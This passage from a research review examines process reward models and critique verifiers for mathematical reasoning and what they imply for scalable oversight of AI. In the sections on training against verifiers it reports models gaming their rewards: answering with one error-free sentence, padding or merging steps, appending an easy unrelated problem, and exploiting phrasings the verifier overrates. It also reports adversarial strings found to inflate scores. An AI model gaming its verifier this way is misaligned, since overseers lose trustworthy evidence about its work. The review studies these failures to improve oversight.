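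Requiring more successes doesn't solve the problem. Zhang and colleagues tried thresholds from one to seven successes in eight completions, and PRMs got worse at both selecting solutions and locating errors as the threshold rose. A stricter threshold rejects more false steps, but it presumably also rejects many correct steps on hard problems, where the completer often fails even from a correct step.

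Xie and colleagues tested the explanation more directly. They used a language model to find successful continuations that explicitly corrected the step in question, and counted these as failures. On the MATH part of *ProcessBench*, a PRM trained on the corrected labels located 41.9% of first errors, compared with 21.5% for one trained on the original labels. The two PRMs accepted sound solutions at similar rates (78.5% and 77.8%, respectively). This is good evidence that self-correction by the completer causes much of the tolerance, although the corrected labels may also reflect some knowledge from the model that read the continuations.

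Imbalanced labels, which Agrawal and colleagues blame for lenient PRMs, could add to the problem. But PRM800K's labels are also imbalanced, and the PRM trained on them was not especially likely to accept errors in solutions that reached the right answer.

Testing PRMs by best-of-N selection can hide this weakness or even favor PRMs that have it, because the test scores only the final answer, however bad the reasoning. When Zhang and colleagues compared PRMs trained on their own continuation labels, a judge's labels and human labels, the average best-of-8 accuracies were 65.9%, 65.3% and 64.9%. On *ProcessBench* the order was reversed, and the PRM trained on human labels was far ahead. The best-of-8 differences are small, but a developer choosing by that test would have picked the PRM that was worst at finding errors.

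In the same study, four publicly available PRMs gave their lowest step score to the final step in more than 40% of solutions. Zhang and colleagues interpret this as a sign that such PRMs have drifted towards judging outcomes. Even a PRM that predicted success perfectly would score this way, because the solver may still correct a false step, and the chance of that reaches zero only once it has written the wrong answer. A developer who uses such a PRM's lowest score to locate the error will therefore pick out the final answer instead of the false step.

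## What happens when models are trained against a verifier, and attempts to repair it

Best-of-N selection only chooses among solutions a model already writes. Training against a verifier changes what the model writes, so a pattern that scores slightly higher can spread to nearly every solution.

### Why training magnifies a small bias

Most of the experiments below use Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a form of reinforcement learning. The model writes a group of solutions to one problem, the verifier scores them, and training makes the higher-scoring ones more likely. In the standard version, the weight of solution $i$ is

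$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mu}{\sigma},$$

where $r_i$ is its score and $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation of the group's scores. Suppose four solutions to the pen problem all end at six bags. Three score 0.20, and the fourth, which uses "therefore" more often, scores 0.23. The fourth gets a weight of 1.73 and the others get −0.58 each. A gap of 0.3 would give exactly the same weights. If a group contains no correct solution, training pushes at full strength towards whatever separates the wrong ones.

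Developers usually add a penalty for drifting from the original model, but this only limits the effect. Agrawal and colleagues derive what such training would produce at its optimum. Compared with the original model, the odds of one candidate step over another would change by a factor of $e^{\Delta r/\beta}$, where $\Delta r$ is the difference in their scores and $\beta$ is the strength of the penalty. If $\beta$ is 0.01, a score advantage of 0.03 multiplies a step's odds over its rival by about 20.

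### High scores without right answers

In March 2026, Tiwari and colleagues trained a Qwen model with 1.5 billion parameters on problems from AIME 2024, using a PRM's scores as the only reward. With Skywork's 1.5-billion-parameter PRM, the average score rose from about 0.1 to over 0.8, but accuracy peaked at 3% to 4%, or about one of the exam's 30 problems. With Qwen's 7-billion-parameter PRM, the score reached 1.0 within 100 updates and accuracy fell to zero.

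They then measured how much of the gain under Skywork's PRM depended on wording. On problems from the 2025 exam, which the model hadn't trained on, its solutions averaged 0.246 before training and 0.641 after. Rewording the trained model's solutions without changing the mathematics lowered the average to 0.472. The share of the gain that vanished with the wording is

$$\frac{0.641 - 0.472}{0.641 - 0.246} = \frac{0.169}{0.395} \approx 43\%.$$

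This is the best evidence so far that step-level verifiers respond to surface style. In the earlier test on ordinary solutions, rewording lowered the score from Skywork's larger PRM by only 0.02. Here the drop was eight times as large, presumably because training had taught the model phrasings that this PRM overrates. A PRM can therefore seem insensitive to style until a model is trained against it.

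The other 57% of the gain remained after rewording, but rewording doesn't change the number of steps, their order or the general approach, so this share doesn't measure correctness. The 43% is approximate because the team didn't reword the untrained model's solutions for comparison. If rewording had lowered their scores by 0.02, the share due to wording would be about 38%.

The model was small and the problems were very hard for it, so most groups of solutions probably contained no correct one for training to reinforce. The near-zero accuracy is therefore unsurprising, and it is weak evidence about problems the model can sometimes solve. The PRM still failed, because a verifier that recognized errors would have kept giving those solutions low scores.

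Skywork's small PRM also seems unusually easy to fool. Tiwari and colleagues separately searched for 100-token strings that would raise the scores of wrong solutions, then tried them on eight solutions to new problems. The string for the small PRM raised its average score from 0.305 to 0.924. The strings they found were mostly formatting and connecting words such as "therefore" and "thus". Strings found the same way raised the larger Skywork PRM's average only from 0.320 to 0.377 and didn't raise the average from Qwen's PRM at all. The 43% might therefore have been much lower with a stronger PRM.

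### Solutions that avoid mistakes by doing nothing

Training against Qwen's PRM failed differently. The model learned to answer every problem with only the sentence "Alright, let's solve this problem step by step." The reward was the lowest score given to any step, and this single step contained no error, so the response received the full reward.

This trick works because the response contains no errors, not because it is fluent. Qwen's PRM checks for the first wrong step, and it correctly found none. In the pen problem, "Let's count the pens" would likewise beat a correct solution whose lowest step score was 0.70. A better error finder would have the same problem if "no mistakes found" were still the only goal of training. Requiring a final answer would rule out this particular trick.

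Rahman, Gorantla and colleagues (2025) restrict the format of solutions in *ScalePRM*. Their verifier comments on each step and then gives a verdict on the whole solution. When they left the format unrestricted, the model learned to attempt the problem and then append an unrelated one that it could solve. The verifier assessed the appended problem and gave full marks, while accuracy on the real problems fell to nearly zero.

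Other tricks exploited the way the reward counted steps. One version of the reward was

$$r = 0.4 \cdot \frac{k}{n} + 0.6 \cdot y,$$

where $k$ of the $n$ steps pass and $y$ is 1 if the verifier accepts the solution and 0 otherwise. If 8 of 10 steps pass, splitting some easy arithmetic into ten more correct steps raises the share from 0.8 to 0.9 and the reward by 0.04, without fixing anything. The model found this out. One solution grew from 19 steps to 39 between updates 80 and 270. Another version divided each step's reward by the number of steps, and the model responded by putting its entire solution into a single step. As with the padded solutions earlier, the weakness was in the aggregation, although the verifier also missed more errors as solutions got longer.

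### Training runs that raised accuracy

With the format rules in place, the same verifier worked well as a reward. Rahman and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model and tested it on six sets of mathematics problems. Its average accuracy rose from 34.5% to 47.4%, compared with 43.9% when the reward came from checking final answers against the answer key. The three contest sets are small, so single attempts are noisy, but averaging 16 attempts per problem gives a similar advantage, 45.2% to 41.4%. Random rewards produced no improvement, so training alone does not explain the gain.

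Two more studies found that step rewards beat answer checking. Juneja, Nathani and Wang (2025), in *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models*, trained Google's Gemma-3-12B with a PRM alongside an answer check. Palandye, Glick and Kaul (2026), in *Reward Granularity in RLVR*, rewarded a tiny Qwen model for each calculation that matched a reference solution, without using a learned verifier.

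| Training run | Test | Before training | Answer check only | With step judgments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rahman and colleagues | Six mathematics sets | 34.5% | 43.9% | 47.4% |
| Juneja and colleagues | MATH500 | 76.8% | 80.0% | 86.8% |
| Palandye and colleagues | Grade-school problems | 33.1% | 53.8% | 63.7% |

These gains don't show that the rewards taught better reasoning. Palandye and colleagues had a language model judge whether the reasoning was coherent in solutions to 45 problems. It judged 56% of the solutions coherent before any training, 40% after training on answers alone, and 22% after training on step rewards alone. The model trained on step rewards had learned to produce the right intermediate numbers amid a lot of repetition and contradiction. Giving the final answer a 10% weight in the reward raised the share of coherent solutions to 60% and lowered accuracy by less than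 three points.

Verifiers that were better at finding errors also did not always make better rewards. Rahman and colleagues trained a version of their verifier that judges each step without written comments. It did slightly better on *ProcessBench* than the version with comments (67.5 against 65.7), but using it as a reward produced an average accuracy of 40.3% over 16 attempts, compared with 45.2% for the version with comments. In *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation*, training against the paper's own PRM gave an average accuracy 2.1 points higher than training against Qwen's, although Qwen's PRMs score higher on *ProcessBench*. In the same comparison, training against an ordinary supervised PRM lowered accuracy below the untrained model's 59.2%, and three other PRMs did worse than answer checking.

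The main reward in *ScalePRM* used only the verdict on the whole solution, so the verifier had to detect errors but not locate them. A variant used the step judgments, ignoring steps judged correct in rejected solutions and steps judged wrong in accepted ones. If the verifier rejected the six-bag solution for its subtraction, for example, training would discourage step 2 but not step 1. The variant raised average accuracy on three sets of competition problems from 41.1% to 44.0%. This is some evidence that knowing where the error is helps training, although this method also led to padding when there was no penalty for extra steps.

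The length of training also matters. *Unsupervised Process Reward Models* (May 2026) reports that a 1.5-billion-parameter model gained four points more from training with the unsupervised PRM than with answer checking, but a 7-billion-parameter model learned to exploit both that PRM and a supervised one before training ended. *When Fine-Grained Credit Assignment Helps and Hurts* (2026) trained agents to edit videos and found that the process reward kept rising after update 30 while the quality of the edits fell. The agents kept gathering evidence and often stopped before committing to a finished edit. Phasing out the process reward between updates 20 and 30 prevented this. With that schedule, the score on one editing task improved by 0.141 over the untrained model, compared with 0.050 when only the result earned a reward.

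### Teaching a PRM to compare steps

Limiting the reward does not fix the verifier's faults. Correcting scores for length removes one of them. Agrawal and colleagues try to fix a broader one, the tendency of PRMs to accept wrong steps that look plausible. They attribute this tendency to training data in which most steps are correct.

Their method, PRISM (June 2026), trains a PRM on pairs of steps that follow the same prefix, one right and one wrong. The loss for a pair is

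$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma(r_{\text{right}} - r_{\text{wrong}}),$$

where $\sigma$ is now the sigmoid function. Only the difference between the scores matters, so approving everything no longer pays. PRM800K yielded about 26,000 such pairs. To get more, they took later steps from the same solution and treated them as wrong continuations of an earlier prefix. In the pen problem, "28 ÷ 4 = 7 bags" would be a wrong continuation of step 1. The division is true, but nothing before it supports the 28. This brought the total to about 220,000 pairs without new human labels.

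On *PRMBench*, the share of wrong steps that Qwen's PRM accepted fell from 69.3% to 47.1%, while the share of right steps it rejected rose from 4.3% to 12.7%. After the last stage of training, the score for circular reasoning had risen from 55.0 to 66.0 and the score for missing conditions from 57.7 to 62.4. The average for the four categories of false, contradictory or misapplied claims was 71.0 before and after. PRISM apparently improved the PRM's detection of steps that lack support, which is what the extra pairs contain, but did little for its detection of false claims.

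*ProcessBench* directly tests whether verifiers can locate errors. The table shows average scores across its four problem sets, after correcting two columns in the PRISM results that appear to have been swapped. The table also includes a repair that *The Hidden Signal of Verifier Strictness* proposes for critique models.

| Verifier | Faulty solutions with the right step named | Sound solutions accepted | F1 |
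|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen's 7B PRM | 61.9% | 89.1% | 73.0 |
| The same PRM after PRISM | 65.6% | 80.3% | 72.3 |
| Qwen3-8B as a critique model | 60.6% | 83.2% | 69.9 |
| The same model with selective steering | 63.7% | 83.7% | 72.3 |

With PRISM, the PRM locates the first error slightly more often but rejects many more sound solutions. On this task, PRISM seems mostly to make the PRM stricter. Strictness doesn't explain the whole change, though, because PRISM also gave a better trade-off across cutoffs on *PRMBench*.

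Agrawal and colleagues argue that the trade is worth making, because false alarms only slow a search while missed errors cap its success. Suppose a verifier gives yes-or-no verdicts, a share $p$ of solutions is good, and the verifier accepts a share $a$ of the bad ones and rejects a share $m$ of the good ones. With enough samples, the chance of selecting a good solution approaches

$$\frac{p(1-m)}{p(1-m) + (1-p)a}.$$

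If 20% of solutions are good and the verifier rejects none of them, lowering $a$ from 0.50 to 0.25 raises the limit from 33% to 50%. Rejecting good solutions lowers the limit unless $a$ is zero. If the stricter verifier also rejects 30% of the good solutions, the limit is 41% instead of 50%.

Their reinforcement learning results are hard to interpret, partly because they don't report the untrained model's accuracy. A 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model trained against the repaired PRM scored 42.5% on grade-school problems, compared with 31.2% for the original PRM, but accuracy fell slightly on two harder sets. Palandye and colleagues trained a model a third of that size using only answer checks, and it reached 53.8% on similar problems, so both PRMs may have been poor rewards in this setup.

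### Training against an opponent

A fixed set of labelled errors can't cover the new errors that a model learns to make when it is trained for reward. Juneja and colleagues (ICML 2026) therefore train a PRM against a generator, a second model that turns correct steps into wrong ones. The generator scores 1 for a wrong step that the PRM accepts, 0 for a wrong step that the PRM catches, and −1 if the step is still correct. The PRM gains a point for each correct judgment and loses one for each mistake.

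Automatic checks determine whether the new step is wrong by comparing its numbers, symbols and units with those in a reference step. The two steps must be similar but not identical. These checks don't rely on another language model to judge the step, but a valid step that uses a different method could fail the comparison.

The generator's errors became subtler as training went on. In a problem about a die that changes after the first roll, it miscounted the odd faces early in training. Later, it correctly calculated the chance of success in each of two cases but averaged the results without weighting them, although one case was twice as likely as the other.

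The PRM remained weak on some other kinds of errors, which the generator rarely produced. It accepted a proof that applied a test for alternating series to a series whose signs don't alternate from term to term, and another that used an inequality outside the range where it holds.

Juneja and colleagues report that their PRM matched the human step labels in PRM800K better than the alternatives did, but they don't test whether it finds the first error in a whole solution. They also report that search guided by their PRM scored an average of 3.4 points higher than search guided by the strongest other PRM, though a simple average of their published scores gives a difference of about 2.3 points.

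The training result in the earlier table, 86.8% on MATH500, is more impressive. Another PRM in the same setup reached 83.0%, so the choice of PRM mattered. But the reward also checked the final answer, which would have blocked the empty sentence that Qwen's PRM rewarded. The study doesn't train a model on the PRM's scores alone or reword the results afterwards, so it can't show whether adversarial training closes the loophole that Tiwari and colleagues found.

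### Adjusting a critique model's strictness

Critique models can also be too lenient or too strict, and their written checks may affect their verdicts less than they appear to. *The Hidden Signal of Verifier Strictness* (May 2026) examines the model's internal state at the line break just before it starts writing about a step. This state already shows whether the model leans towards accepting or rejecting the step.

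To find that leaning, the study had a model check the same faulty solutions 16 times each and kept those where it sometimes named the error and sometimes approved everything. The study then subtracted the model's average internal state before a wrong approval from its average state before a correct rejection. Adding the resulting direction to the model's internal state while it writes makes it stricter. A second direction, derived from checks of sound solutions, makes it more lenient.

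In one example, a solution simplified $(x - 16 + 100) - 25$ to $x + 44$. The unaltered model repeated the mistake and approved the step. With the stricter setting, it calculated the correct result, $x + 59$, and rejected the step. The model could evidently do the calculation but hadn't done it in its first check, which was closer to justifying the step than testing it.

Applying one setting to every solution reduces one kind of mistake but increases the other. On the MATH part of *ProcessBench*, the best strict setting cut missed errors by a third, and the best lenient setting cut false alarms by 57%. The study's full method, VerifySteer, avoids much of this tradeoff. A small separate model, the probe, first estimates whether the solution is correct. VerifySteer then makes the verifier stricter on solutions that look wrong and more lenient on those that look right, intervening only where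 the verifier's internal state doesn't already lean that way.

The table above shows a modest improvement in locating errors, with no loss of accuracy on sound solutions. The gain was larger for FARE-20B, a model trained for verification, on the harder *Hard2Verify* problems. The share of faulty solutions in which it correctly located the error rose from 28.5% to 37.3%, and the share of sound solutions it accepted rose from 76.2% to 81.0%. A change in strictness alone would not have raised both.

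However, the probe evaluates the solution as a whole before the verifier checks any step. If its estimate relies on the final answer or on polished writing, VerifySteer will make the verifier more lenient towards solutions that reach the right answer through wrong reasoning. The study doesn't report results for such solutions separately.

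## What this means for overseeing more capable systems

In scalable oversight, a human reviewer acts on the verifier's flags, so a flag should show where the error is, not just that one exists. In the pen problem, the verifier flags the correct division in step 3. A reviewer who checks only that step may conclude that the flag was a false alarm and approve a solution with a wrong answer. A more careful reviewer will read the whole solution, but then the flag's location hasn't saved them any work.

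*Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (Saunders, Yeh and colleagues, 2022) described having models write critiques for human reviewers, and OpenAI's CriticGPT (2024) looked for bugs in model-written code. *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review* (Nie, Ye and colleagues, 2026) groups the two as tools that help people find flaws but leave the final decision to them. Later measurements let us estimate how much help a reviewer would get.

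### What a reviewer gets from 1,000 solutions

In the physics study by Yeadon and colleagues, eight models judged solutions without seeing the reference answer. On average, they flagged 61.9% of faulty solutions, correctly identified the faulty step in 26.1% of them, and accepted 65.5% of sound solutions. The strongest model, Claude Fable 5, flagged 72.6% of faulty solutions and accepted 96.1% of sound ones. The table applies these rates to a hypothetical system that writes 1,000 solutions, 100 of them faulty.

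| | Average verifier | Claude Fable 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Faulty solutions flagged | 62 | 73 |
| Sound solutions flagged | 310 | 35 |
| All flags | 372 | 108 |
| Chance that a flagged solution is faulty | 17% | 67% |
| Faulty solutions accepted | 38 | 27 |

Only about 26 of the average verifier's 372 flags, or 7%, mark the step with the error. Another 36 mark the wrong step in a faulty solution, and the other 310 are false alarms. Fable 5 cuts the false alarms by almost 90% but catches only 11 more faulty solutions, so its main advantage is saving the reviewer time. If reading a solution takes an hour, finding one faulty solution takes ten hours without a verifier, six with the average one and about an hour and a half with Fable 5.

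A flag on the wrong step can still help if the reviewer also reads the steps around it. Of the 36 misplaced flags, about 21 come after the first error and 15 before it. A reviewer who never misses an error would catch 26 faulty solutions by checking only the flagged steps, 47 by reading from the start up to each flag, and 62 by reading every flagged solution in full.

These figures depend heavily on how common errors are. If only 10 of the 1,000 solutions were faulty, Fable 5 would flag about 7 of them along with 39 sound ones. A flagged solution would then have a 16% chance of being faulty, about the same as with the average verifier in the table. More capable systems should make fewer mistakes, so a verifier has to keep improving for its flags to stay as trustworthy. Verifiers might also become less accurate, because the remaining errors could be harder to see.

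### When acting on a flag helps

A flag is useful only if someone acts on it, and acting on it can do harm. *Detection Is Not Enough* (October 2026) measured this on grade-school problems with Llama 2 7B, an old, weak model. When a detector flagged a solution as suspicious, the model tried the problem again, and the new answer replaced the old one.

The detector flagged 540 of 1,319 solutions, and 473 of those were wrong. The retries repaired 58 of the wrong answers (12.3%) but damaged 50 of the 67 right ones (74.6%). The net gain was 8 questions, which could easily be chance. If $R$ is the repair rate and $D$ the damage rate, retrying helps only when the share of flagged solutions that are wrong exceeds

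$$\frac{D}{R+D} = \frac{0.746}{0.123+0.746} \approx 86\%.$$

The detector's share was 87.6%, so it barely passed. Fable 5's flags in the table would fall well short of passing. Retrying all 108 solutions at these rates would repair about 9 and damage about 26.

The threshold depends as much on the response to a flag as on the verifier. Suppose a human reviewer corrects 60% of the faulty solutions they are sent and introduces errors into 2% of the sound ones (both figures are invented). The threshold drops to about 3%, and even the average verifier's flags would lead to more right answers, though the reviews would take a lot of time. *Detection Is Not Enough* recommends that researchers also measure both rates for human review and for other responses, such as passing the problem to a larger model.

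With this model, better detection would have achieved little. A perfect detector making the same number of retries would have gained about 66 questions, or five percentage points, while the existing detector would have gained about 187 if the repair rate had been 50%. Repairs were rare partly because at most 16% of the failed solutions contained correct work before a first false equation. Diagnosing the error helped somewhat. On failures from the training problems, retries succeeded 18.5% of the time with a diagnosis and 15.1% without one. A current model would probably repair more and damage less, but the same formula would apply.

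*Detection Is Not Enough* also tests a way to catch mistakes that leave every equation true. The method treats the solution's arithmetic as a small program, changes one number in the question and compares the program's result with the model's answer to the new question. Suppose a solution to the pen problem wrongly assumes 8 broken pens in every box. If the new question says 4 broken pens, the program gives (36 − 12) ÷ 4 = 6 bags. A model that reads the new question correctly answers 8, and the mismatch reveals the error. If the model misreads the new question in the same way, the two answers match and the test supports the wrong solution.

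The test rejected 81% of solutions with a wrong plan or a misread question, but also 46% of correct ones. A pass was much more informative than a failure, since 61% of the solutions that passed were correct, compared with 32% of all those tested. A pass could therefore help a reviewer decide which solutions to leave alone.

### Checking each reported error

Most of the verifiers discussed so far read a solution and give a verdict. Several newer designs require the verifier to identify a specific error, then check whether the claimed error is real.

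Huang and Yang (2025), in *Winning Gold at IMO 2025 with a Model-Agnostic Verification-and-Refinement Pipeline*, used the same model to write and check solutions to International Mathematical Olympiad problems. The model writes a solution and tries to improve it. Then, prompted as a strict grader, it writes a bug report that quotes each doubtful passage and classifies the problem as a critical error or a gap in the justification. An optional pass reviews the report and deletes unfounded items. The model then revises its solution, and the cycle repeats. The pipeline accepts a solution only if it passes five separate checks.

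With Gemini 2.5 Pro, Grok-4 or GPT-5, the pipeline solved five of the six problems from 2025. The same models scored between 21% and 38% when they picked the best of 32 attempts. MathArena, an independent evaluation project, ran the pipeline with Gemini on a university competition, where it scored 94.5%, compared with 57.7% for Gemini alone. These results are good evidence for the pipeline as a whole but not for the verifier, because the pipeline also gives the model much more time to think. Huang and Yang didn't measure how often the verifier was right, but their impression is that it rarely misses a critical error and sometimes objects to steps that any mathematician would accept.

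A rule requiring five clean checks needs a way to handle false alarms. If the checks were independent, a sound solution would pass all five 82% of the time at Fable 5's false-alarm rate in the physics study, but only 12% of the time at the average verifier's. Reviewing the bug report removes some false alarms, and rewriting a disputed passage may satisfy the verifier next time. Repeated checks by one model aren't independent, though, so it may miss the same error all five times. Huang and Yang don't report the total compute used. Gemini could use up to 32,768 reasoning tokens per call, so the five final checks alone could take about 164,000.

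Nie and colleagues separate the two jobs more fully in a system called OSVerify. A "proposer" splits the solution into smaller and smaller parts and looks for possible errors in each, using the whole solution as context. A "validator" then judges each proposed error separately, 16 times, as imaginary, minor or serious enough to invalidate the solution. The solution's score is the highest share of "serious" verdicts that any proposed error receives, and OSVerify rejects the solution if that share reaches a threshold.

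The threshold reflects a particular use. In a search for new results most candidates are wrong, and experts read the ones that the verifier passes. Discarding a rare correct proof is costly, so Nie and colleagues limit the share of valid solutions that the verifier may reject, then try to reject as many invalid ones as possible. If a share $p$ of the candidates is valid, and the verifier passes a share $a$ of the invalid ones and rejects a share $m$ of the valid ones, the number of candidates an expert has to read for each valid one is

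$$1 + \frac{(1-p)\,a}{p\,(1-m)}.$$

On research-level problems, a vote among 16 ordinary checks by gpt-oss-120b rejected 35.9% of invalid solutions while rejecting at most 5% of valid ones. Under the same limit, OSVerify rejected 58.0% of invalid solutions with the same model, and 62.3% with a trained validator. If one candidate in ten is valid, an expert reads about 7.1 candidates per valid one with voting, 5.0 with OSVerify and 4.6 with the trained validator. Across three benchmarks, OSVerify left 46% fewer invalid candidates to review than voting did, and 57% fewer with the trained validator.

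The team chose the thresholds on the same solutions it used for the test, so a user who has to set one in advance may do somewhat worse. The scores also count any rejection of an invalid solution as a success, even if the confirmed error isn't the real one, so they measure only detection. The method still gives the reviewer a specific error to look at.

On *Hard2Verify*, OSVerify used roughly 187,000 tokens per solution, about half of them for validation. Voting with the same number of tokens doesn't seem to work as well. On problems from the Putnam, a North American university competition, voting rejected 41% of invalid solutions and OSVerify rejected 86% at about 128,000 tokens per solution, again with at most 5% of valid solutions rejected.

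### Checking one module at a time

In *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification* (May 2026), a language model first rewrites the proof as modules, each containing premises, a conclusion and the argument connecting them, in ordinary language. A verifier then checks each module separately, assuming that any earlier results the module uses are correct. Another model combines the reported errors into a verdict, and the user can set how strict it is.

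In one of its examples, an olympiad solution first shows that a set can't contain both a number and its negative. A later lemma uses this as if it meant that all the nonzero numbers in the set had the same sign. The set {1, −2} satisfies the first statement but not the second. A reader could easily miss the change in a long proof. In the rewritten version, the earlier result is listed among the lemma's premises, directly beside the argument that misuses it.

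This is also one way to handle propagated errors. The module containing a false result fails, while later modules that use the result correctly can pass, so the verifier flags the step that introduced the error. This depends on the model rewriting the proof faithfully. If the model corrects a mistake while rewriting, the verifier won't see it, so the method includes an optional step that compares the original and rewritten proofs and repairs differences.

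The study built a benchmark of 109 known errors from 100 mathematics papers that their authors later corrected. Checking these papers is much closer to real oversight than checking contest problems, because the papers are long and their authors had initially missed the errors. With GPT-5.4 mini, the method found more of the errors than direct checking did and raised fewer complaints that matched no known error. But even after eight runs, both approaches missed roughly 40% of the known errors and raised several such complaints per paper. Some of these complaints may be correct, since the benchmark labels only the errors that the papers' authors disclosed.

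A smaller test required verifiers to explain each error correctly as well as locate it. It used 16 AI-written proofs of research problems, in which expert referees had found 24 errors. With GPT-5.5, one run found 66% of the errors, and 77% of its complaints were correct. Direct checking found 54%, with 76% of complaints correct. The 12-point difference amounts to only about three errors. The study also kept only proofs on which the referees agreed, which excluded cases that are harder to judge.

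The study doesn't report the cost per proof. The method needs rewriting and a separate call for each module, but each call stays short however long the proof is. In the GPT-5.5 test, the team reused one rewrite per proof to save money.

Nie and colleagues compared these designs using gpt-oss-120b on *Hard2Verify*, with each design rejecting at most 5% of valid solutions. Voting on whole solutions rejected 69% of invalid ones, OSVerify rejected 85%, and voting on modules of the proof rejected 90%. Adding OSVerify's validator to the modules raised this to 94%.

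### Computer-checked proofs and OpenAI's 722 manuscripts

A proof checker such as Lean removes the need to trust a model's judgment of the steps. If a proof compiles without unproved assumptions, its conclusion follows from its definitions and premises. Liehr, Muñoz-Lahoz and Taylor stress in *A Beginner's Guide on How to Autoformalize Mathematics in Lean* that a compiled proof doesn't guarantee that the formal statement means what the mathematician intended. The reviewer still has to read the statement and its definitions, but not every step.

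Until recently, translating proofs into Lean took too much work for most research. *Pseudo-Formalization* estimated that research mathematics would take months or years of expert work. By November 2026, *Lean for the working mathematician* (Taylor, 2026) gave instructions that any mathematician with a subscription to a frontier model could follow, and the guide by Liehr and colleagues has prompts for self-contained papers of up to 150 pages. Time estimates are scarce. *Lean 4 Formal Proofs* (Thakker, 2026), a post on a training company's blog, reports that verifying OpenAI's Navier–Stokes result in Lean took 17 hours, against a traditional estimate of 40 hours per textbook page.

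OpenAI's release of October 6, 2026 shows how these checks work in practice. The company published 722 mathematics manuscripts by an unreleased model that had worked on about 4,000 problems, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026). OpenAI estimates that each result took computing power equal to about three hours of ChatGPT Pro use, as Chen (2026) reports in *OpenAI Releases 722 AI Math Manuscripts, Warns of Errors*. An expert could easily spend longer than that reading one manuscript.

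OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts a day after releasing them in a batch of 722. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reports that a sign error invalidated an argument in one of them and a construction that the other two relied on. The error propagated between whole papers, not just between steps. A reviewer could have checked every step in either dependent paper and still missed the problem, because the sign error was elsewhere.

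None of the three came with Lean code. About 45% of the manuscripts did, according to Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog about Lean for mathematicians. But for about 38 of 290 theorems, the code doesn't state the paper's main theorem, according to a passage from the post that theHigherGeometer (2026) quotes on Mastodon. One manuscript claims to prove Lech's multiplicity conjecture, a problem in algebra open since 1960, but the main theorem in its code is only a corollary from the paper. OpenAI hadn't said otherwise, but a reader who saw that the paper came with Lean code and looked no further would overestimate what the computer had checked.

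Xena therefore recommends testing AI-written Lean code before relying on it, and notes that nobody had yet done this systematically for OpenAI's release. Testing is a much smaller job than refereeing the papers. The reviewer also looks for a different problem, because the main risk is now that the Lean theorem differs from the one in the paper, rather than that the proof contains a false step.

Nie and colleagues offer some evidence about manuscripts without Lean code. They ran OSVerify, with stronger models than in their benchmark tests, on 11 OpenAI preprints that each addressed a central problem. It found mathematical mistakes in all 11, and experts confirmed them. The main conclusions still held after the mistakes were corrected. A verifier that reported only "this paper contains an error" would have been right every time but would not have helped an editor decide which papers to trust.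 The editor would also need to know where each mistake was and whether the conclusion depended on it.

### Work without a clear wrong step

Most work that people might want AI systems to do has no proof checker, and often no agreed list of errors. Even in physics, people can disagree about where an error is. In a pilot for the study by Yeadon and colleagues, six annotators judged the same 18 solutions. Pairs of annotators agreed 93% of the time on whether the final answer was right and 86% on whether there was an error, but only 43% on the exact step, or 64% if neighbouring steps counted as a match. The annotators also rated how coherent each solution was, but the team dropped this question because they gave the same rating in 92% of cases.

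That last result is a bad sign for other fields. Much of what a verifier must judge in a policy memo or business plan is closer to coherence than to arithmetic. Suppose a memo recommends closing a bridge. A verifier can check the quoted traffic figures and whether the memo describes the inspection report accurately, but reasonable people may disagree about the final step, that the danger justifies the disruption. *Pseudo-Formalization* suggests that separating premises from conclusions would help in the empirical sciences too. This seems plausible, but the paper's tests cover only mathematical proofs. In the closest evidence from less formal writing, the automatic paper reviewers that Dycke and Gurevych tested reacted no more to damaged reasoning than to harmless edits.

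The errors in these studies were also ordinary mistakes. Yeadon and colleagues warn that their results don't estimate how well a verifier would do against reasoning designed to evade it. A system trained against its verifier may learn to avoid being flagged while still making errors, so error rates measured before that training may no longer hold.

The arithmetic of false alarms still applies, because it depends only on how often a verifier is right and how common errors are. The rule for when to act on a flag still applies too. An organisation could use both without agreeing on which step went wrong first, by recording whether decisions improved after a reviewer followed the flags. It would need to compare them with similar decisions made without flags, and it would need some way to tell which decisions turned out well. It might take years to tell whether a bridge closure turned out well,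 and when a decision prevents an accident, there may be nothing to observe.
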